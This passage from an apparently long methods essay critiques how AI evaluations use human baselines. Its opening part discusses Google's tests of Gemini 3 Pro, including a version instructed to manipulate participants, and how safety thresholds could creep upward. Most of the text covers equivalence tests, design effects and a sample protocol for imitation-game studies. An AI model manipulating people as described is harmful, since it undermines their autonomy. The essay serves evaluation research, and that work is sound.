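The cards were the non-AI baseline. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. Participants learned at the end that the organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious.

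On public policy, people who talked to either version of the model were more likely than card readers to strengthen or reverse their opinion and to agree to sign a petition, but they were not detectably more likely to donate. On investments, both versions also made people more likely to stake their bonus. On health, the manipulative version reversed more opinions than the cards did, but the version told not to deceive was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing preference.

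These results show that Gemini 3 Pro can influence people, but they are weaker evidence that manipulation was the cause. An automated judge found manipulative techniques in 30.3% of the replies on public policy when the model was instructed to use them and 8.8% when it was not, yet the model was about equally effective on that subject either way. Some of the influence may have come from giving relevant arguments in a conversation, which the cards could not do.

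Akbulut and colleagues also count changes of opinion in a way that poorly matches a threshold about substantial change. A move from 51 to 49 counts as a reversal, but a move from 90 to 51 does not, even though it is almost 20 times as large. Reporting the average change in points alongside these counts would solve the problem.

The next table compares the two companies' tests.

| | OpenAI's Reddit test | Google's manipulation studies |
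|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Randomly selected replies by Reddit users | Information cards |
| Who judges | Human testers | Participants, through their own opinions and actions |
| What the test measures | How often the AI's reply seems more persuasive | Odds of changing an opinion or acting on it |
| What would trigger action | A "high" risk rating, until April 2025 | An alert threshold, then the critical level |

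### What happens when a model crosses the line

Google sets an alert threshold below the critical level as an early warning. When a model reaches it, Google assesses the model more closely and prepares a response, usually additional safeguards. If Google concludes that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, it may raise the alert threshold instead. A model that reaches the critical level needs a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and internal approval before external release.

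At that stage Google may change the baseline to include what other public models can already do, on the grounds that releasing one more model with the same abilities adds little risk. A model could therefore be far more manipulative than anything that existed before generative AI and still qualify for release because a competitor's model is just as manipulative. This reasoning is sound for a single decision, but if every company follows it, the accepted level of risk can rise without any company deciding that it should.

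Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model was more effective than the non-AI baseline but not significantly more effective than earlier models, and that it did not reach the alert threshold. Comparing a model with earlier ones is useful but could miss gradual progress. If each of five releases persuaded two percentage points more people than the last, each increase might be too small to be significant, but the total would be ten points. A fixed non-AI baseline avoids this problem as long as Google keeps using the same cards with similar participants. Results from one country may not be enough, because Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and the US on most measures.

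Developers were still testing for manipulation in 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) includes harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities it assesses. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on manipulation that covers testing by independent organisations.

Google's flip cards work well for testing whether talking to an AI influences people more than reading does. They are a weaker baseline for estimating how much an AI would help a fraudster or propagandist, who could already hire people to hold conversations, and would exaggerate what the AI adds to each conversation. Adding a group that talks to paid human persuaders with the same hidden goals would correct this. It would also add expense, as Hackenburg and colleagues paid their professional canvassers £140 an hour. The comparison should also include the cost per person persuaded,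 because an AI that is no more manipulative than a hired caller could still do far more harm if it can make a million calls for the same money.

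## Sample sizes and tests of equivalence

Researchers often conclude that an AI system matches people because a statistical test found no significant difference. But small experiments can miss real differences, so a machine is more likely to pass by this rule if researchers run fewer games. In the five-minute games with Prolific participants, GPT-4.5 without a persona won 32 of 76 games, or 42%. Jones and Bergen call it indistinguishable from people in that group because its win rate was not significantly below 50% (p = 0.09). The same win rate over 300 games would have been significantly below 50% (p ≈ 0.003), and the model would have failed.

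Jones and Bergen again use ELIZA to check that the interrogators were not just guessing, but a program that weak is easy to detect. If a program's true win rate is 17%, the rate ELIZA achieved in the fifteen-minute games, then 13 games give a more than 80% chance of showing that it is below 50%. If the true rate is 45%, it takes about 620 games to have the same chance. LLaMa played 151 fifteen-minute games. If its true rate were 45%, that many games would have only about a one-in-three chance of showing that it was below 50%.

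### Two one-sided tests

No experiment can prove that a difference is exactly zero. As Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, researchers can instead rule out differences large enough to matter. They choose a margin before collecting data, for example a win rate between 45% and 55%, and then run two tests. One checks whether the win rate is above 45%, and the other whether it is below 55%. If p̂ is the observed win rate and n the number of games, the calculations are

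SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

z(lower) = (p̂ − 0.45)/SE and z(upper) = (p̂ − 0.55)/SE.

The machine counts as equivalent to a person if z(lower) is above 1.645 and z(upper) is below −1.645. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at one end.

LLaMa won 84 of its 151 fifteen-minute games, or 55.6%, with a standard error of 4.0 points. Its z(lower) is 2.63, so a true rate below 45% is unlikely. But its z(upper) is 0.16, and it would have to be below −1.645 to show that a true rate above 55% is also unlikely. The 90% interval runs from about 49% to 62%, so LLaMa may be evenly matched with people or may beat them by a clear margin.

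The next table applies the same margin to other results. The last two rows are invented to show outcomes that the real experiments were too small to produce.

| AI witness | Wins | 90% interval | Significantly different from 50%? | Equivalent within 45–55%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa, fifteen minutes | 84 of 151 | 49–62% | No | No |
| GPT-5, fifteen minutes | 89 of 150 | 53–66% | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 without persona, Prolific | 32 of 76 | 33–51% | No | No |
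| ELIZA, fifteen minutes | 16 of 95 | 11–23% | Yes | No |
| Invented example | 430 of 860 | 47–53% | No | Yes |
| Invented example | 5,150 of 10,000 | 51–52% | Yes | Yes |

A "no" in both columns means the experiment has not settled the question. In the last row, the machine wins slightly more often than people, but the difference is too small to matter under this margin.

If the true win rate is 50%, the number of games needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence is

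n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25/Δ²,

where Δ is the distance from 50% to the edge of the margin. The 1.282 comes from dividing the 20% risk of failure equally between the two tests. With a Δ of 0.05, n is about 860. Halving the margin to 2.5 points raises it to about 3,430, and doubling the margin to 10 points lowers it to about 215.

With fewer than about 270 games, no result could show equivalence within five points, because even a win rate of exactly 50% would have too wide a confidence interval. LLaMa's 151 games were therefore too few to pass this test. The estimate of 860 games is also optimistic, because it assumes that the machine's true win rate is exactly 50%, which is unlikely. If the true rate is 52%, 860 games give only a 54% chance of showing equivalence, and an 80% chance requires about 1,720.

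Some claims of equality in persuasion research have stronger support. Hackenburg and colleagues found a tie between coached debaters and the restricted AI, with a 90% interval of about −1.4 to 1.4 points, so the result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of two points. The average in Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis would pass with a margin of 0.1 standard deviations, although the individual studies varied widely.

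### Choosing the margin

The best margin is the smallest difference that would matter in practice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from research on back pain. Patients begin to say that they feel "slightly better" when their pain falls by 9 mm on a 100 mm scale, so researchers can treat smaller differences between treatments as unimportant. A political campaign could similarly choose a margin for persuasion by working out how much more persuasive an AI must be than its canvassers to justify replacing them. The practical importance of a win rate of 53% instead of 50% is harder to judge.

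When there is no practical threshold, Lakens suggests using the smallest difference that researchers can test with good power, given the sample they can collect. For 151 games, this gives a margin of about 12 points either side of 50%, or 38% to 62%. LLaMa's interval ends at 62.3%, slightly outside that range. A margin this wide reflects what the experiment can show, but few people would call a machine that wins 60% of its games indistinguishable from a person.

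Lakens also describes a rule for replications that sets the limit at the effect the original experiment had a 33% chance of detecting. GPT-5 won 59% of 150 games, so the limit would be a win rate of about 56%. If a larger replication found a rate clearly below 56%, GPT-5 might still have an advantage, but one too small for the original experiment to have detected reliably.

The margin can also be based on natural variation. *Two-dimensional reward evaluation in mice* uses a margin of 0.1 because scores in earlier discrimination tests had standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.1. For the imitation game, the margin could come from differences between people. Let s be the spread of human-likeness among human witnesses, as in the earlier calculation of GPT-4.5's rank among people. A person one standard deviation more convincing than average would beat randomly chosen people with probability Φ(s/√(2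 + s²)). We could call a machine equivalent if its win rate lies between those of people one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Spread of human witnesses (s) | Margin | LLaMa, fifteen minutes (49–62%) | GPT-5 (53–66%) | GPT-4.5 with persona (68–77%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 43–57% | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| 0.5 | 37–63% | Equivalent | Not shown | Not shown |
| 1 | 28–72% | Equivalent | Equivalent | Not shown |

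This margin has a clear meaning, but it supports a weaker claim than indistinguishability. If people differ greatly, a machine could win 70% of its games and still count as equivalent. It would be as convincing as many real people, though judges would pick it over most of them.

The table also shows why researchers must fix the margin in advance. Someone who had already seen LLaMa's result could claim equivalence by choosing a margin of 37% to 63%, or claim that the evidence fell short by choosing 45% to 55%. Lakens recommends that any abstract claiming equivalence also state the margin. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* explains other ways to choose one.

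### Judges, witnesses and items are samples too

The figure of 860 assumes the games are independent, but games with the same judge or human witness tend to have similar results, because a perceptive judge will usually be right and a dull witness will usually lose.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, describe the same problem with words in memory experiments, faces in studies of prejudice and therapists in therapy trials. Researchers usually want conclusions that also apply to other words, faces or therapists. If their analysis accounts only for differences between participants, it will produce too many false positives, and the findings may not replicate with new materials. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) lists a 1973 paper by Clark among the many earlier warnings that psychologists had largely ignored.

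The design effect is the factor by which shared judges or witnesses increase the number of games required. If each judge plays m games, it is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between judges. In the detection task reported in *Something's different*, participants accounted for 19% of the variation in accuracy and items for 17%. If ρ is 0.19 and each judge plays ten games, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.19 = 2.71. The 860 games then become about 2,330. With two games per judge, about 1,020 would be enough, although the researchers would have to recruit 510 judges instead of 233.

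Human witnesses add a similar term, (m − 1) × ρ, with their own values of m and ρ. In Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute experiment, each participant was an interrogator twice and a witness twice. The published test statistics match a calculation that treats every game as independent, but a more complex model that found no differences between participants could also produce them. With the values of ρ above, the design effect would be at most 1.36, and LLaMa's interval would widen slightly, to about 48–63%.

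The problem can be much worse with photographs or recordings, because every judge often sees the same ones. Suppose that 100 judges each label the same 50 AI faces, which gives 5,000 answers. With the same values of ρ, the design effect is

1 + 49 × 0.19 + 99 × 0.17 = 27.1,

so the 5,000 answers are worth about 184 independent ones. Even with an unlimited number of judges, the equivalent could never exceed about 294 (50/0.17), because the experiment would still have only 50 faces. If each judge instead saw 50 faces drawn from a set of 500, the same 5,000 answers would be worth about 422 independent ones.

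A mixed model with crossed random effects accounts for both kinds of variation at once. "Crossed" means that each judge meets several items and each item meets several judges. *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) recommends this model for lie detection, where results depend on the speakers as well as the judges. For judgments of human-likeness, it is the multilevel model described earlier, which lets c and d' vary between judges and allows for differences between items. The model estimates each judge's scores partly from other judges' answers, so it doesn't need the corrections for perfect scores that distorted the individual results in the group-chat study.

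Results from a mixed model generalise only to the kinds of thing the researchers sampled. If they test one prompt, the results apply only to that prompt, however many judges and witnesses take part.

### Why 975 conversations are still 19 canvassers

The persuaders in a study are also a sample, like the therapists in Judd and colleagues' example. In the opinion experiment, 19 professional canvassers held 975 conversations, or about 51 each. More conversations would give a better estimate of how persuasive these 19 people are, but a better estimate for canvassers in general would require more canvassers.

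Suppose the change in opinion has a standard deviation of 15 points across conversations with the same canvasser. Over 975 conversations, this variation contributes a standard error of 0.48 points (15/√975). If the canvassers' average effects have a standard deviation of three points, the choice of 19 canvassers contributes a standard error of 0.69 points (3/√19). Holding ten times as many conversations with the same canvassers would reduce the first standard error to 0.15 points but leave the second unchanged.

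Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for differences between persuaders in their analysis, and these seem to have been small. The pooled standard deviation among the laypeople and debaters in their first two experiments was 0.7 points. If canvassers vary as little, the choice of canvassers adds 0.16 points to the standard error. Even if the standard deviation were three points, the chance recruitment of weak canvassers could hardly explain the AI's lead of 5.9 points.

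However, 19 people are too few to measure these differences well. Even if the researchers knew each canvasser's true effect, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation would run from about 24% below the estimate to 48% above it. All 19 came from one British firm. Other firms may recruit or train canvassers differently, and the researchers can't tell from these conversations how much that would matter. The evidence is therefore strong for canvassers like these but weaker for the profession as a whole. The study could have supported a broader claim without more conversations by using five canvassers from each of ten firms, with about 20 conversations per canvasser.

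### Describing the human baseline

Readers can judge a baseline only if the researchers describe it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, includes a checklist for human baselines that also works for persuasion. The table applies the checklist to the canvassers.

| What to report | The canvassers |
|---|---|
| Number of people | 19, with 975 conversations |
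| Qualifications | About 10,000 earlier conversations each (median) |
| Recruitment | One UK firm |
| Conditions and resources | Issues provided seven days in advance; no copying and pasting |
| Result, in the same units as the AI's | 6.9 points above a neutral chat (95% interval 5.4 to 8.5) |
| Differences from the AI's test | The AI had a strategy chosen from earlier research and replied in under a second |

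Studies of persuasion and human-likeness should also report pay and incentives. Under the standard, developers who have no human baseline should explain why and provide another point of comparison, such as expert judgments or earlier models' scores.

Developers do not yet follow these recommendations consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from three leading developers with the standard. All three developers included some of the recommended details, but they reported many inconsistently and left a few out of every report.

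### A protocol for one study

Suppose researchers want to know whether one AI model with one fixed prompt seems as human as ordinary adults in conversations of up to fifteen minutes. They recruit 500 human witnesses and 1,250 judges.

| Task | Judges | Games per judge | Total games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between a person and the AI | 500 | 3 | 1,500 |
| Choose between two people | The same 500 | 1 | 500 |
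| Label one witness at a time | Another 750 | 4 | 3,000, about half with the AI |

Each human witness takes part in eight games: three against the AI, two against another person and three alone with a judge. With the values of ρ used above, the 1,500 games between a person and the AI have a design effect of 1.72 (1 + 2 × 0.19 + 2 × 0.17), so they give about as much information as 870 independent games. The experiment takes up to 2,250 hours of participants' time, which would cost £27,000 at £12 an hour, before bonuses.

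**Margin.** Before collecting data, the researchers register a margin of 45% to 55% for the AI's win rate. For the single-witness games, they use the corresponding range of d', about −0.18 to 0.18. They also register the rule for a margin based on differences between people, and they estimate s partly from whether the same people keep winning the games between two people.

The researchers tell judges in the single-witness games that each witness has a 50% chance of being human. They tell the other judges that one game in four, on average, has two human witnesses, and ask them to always choose the witness who seems more likely to be human. The researchers randomise which side each witness appears on.

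Judges earn a bonus for each correct answer and receive it automatically when both witnesses are human. Human witnesses earn a bonus whenever a judge takes them for human.

If the AI's prompt includes a persona and style advice, the researchers should give the human witnesses the same advice and time to practise. If they chose the prompt from 20 candidates, they should also hold trials for the human witnesses and keep the most convincing ones. Otherwise, they should claim only to have compared a selected prompt with unselected people.

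As an attention check, a few dozen extra games with ELIZA show whether judges can recognise a weak program. These games do not count towards the test of equivalence.

Judges in the single-witness games rate each witness from 1 (certainly AI) to 6 (certainly human), and ratings of 4 or more count as "human". The researchers publish every count, as in this invented example.

| Witness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Called human |
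|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 75 | 135 | 240 | 390 | 405 | 255 | 1,050 of 1,500 (70%) |
| AI | 70 | 130 | 235 | 400 | 415 | 250 | 1,065 of 1,500 (71%) |

They publish the results of the games between a person and the AI separately for each side of the screen. Suppose the AI wins 398 of 750 games on the left and 367 of 750 on the right.

The researchers fit a mixed model with random effects for judges and human witnesses. In this example, the AI's overall win rate is 51%. If the design effect is 1.72 as planned, the 90% interval runs from about 48% to 54%, inside the registered margin. The single-witness games give a d' of −0.03, with a 90% interval of about −0.13 to 0.08 under the same design effect. The AI therefore passes both tests, even though these judges lean strongly towards answering "human" (c = −0.54).
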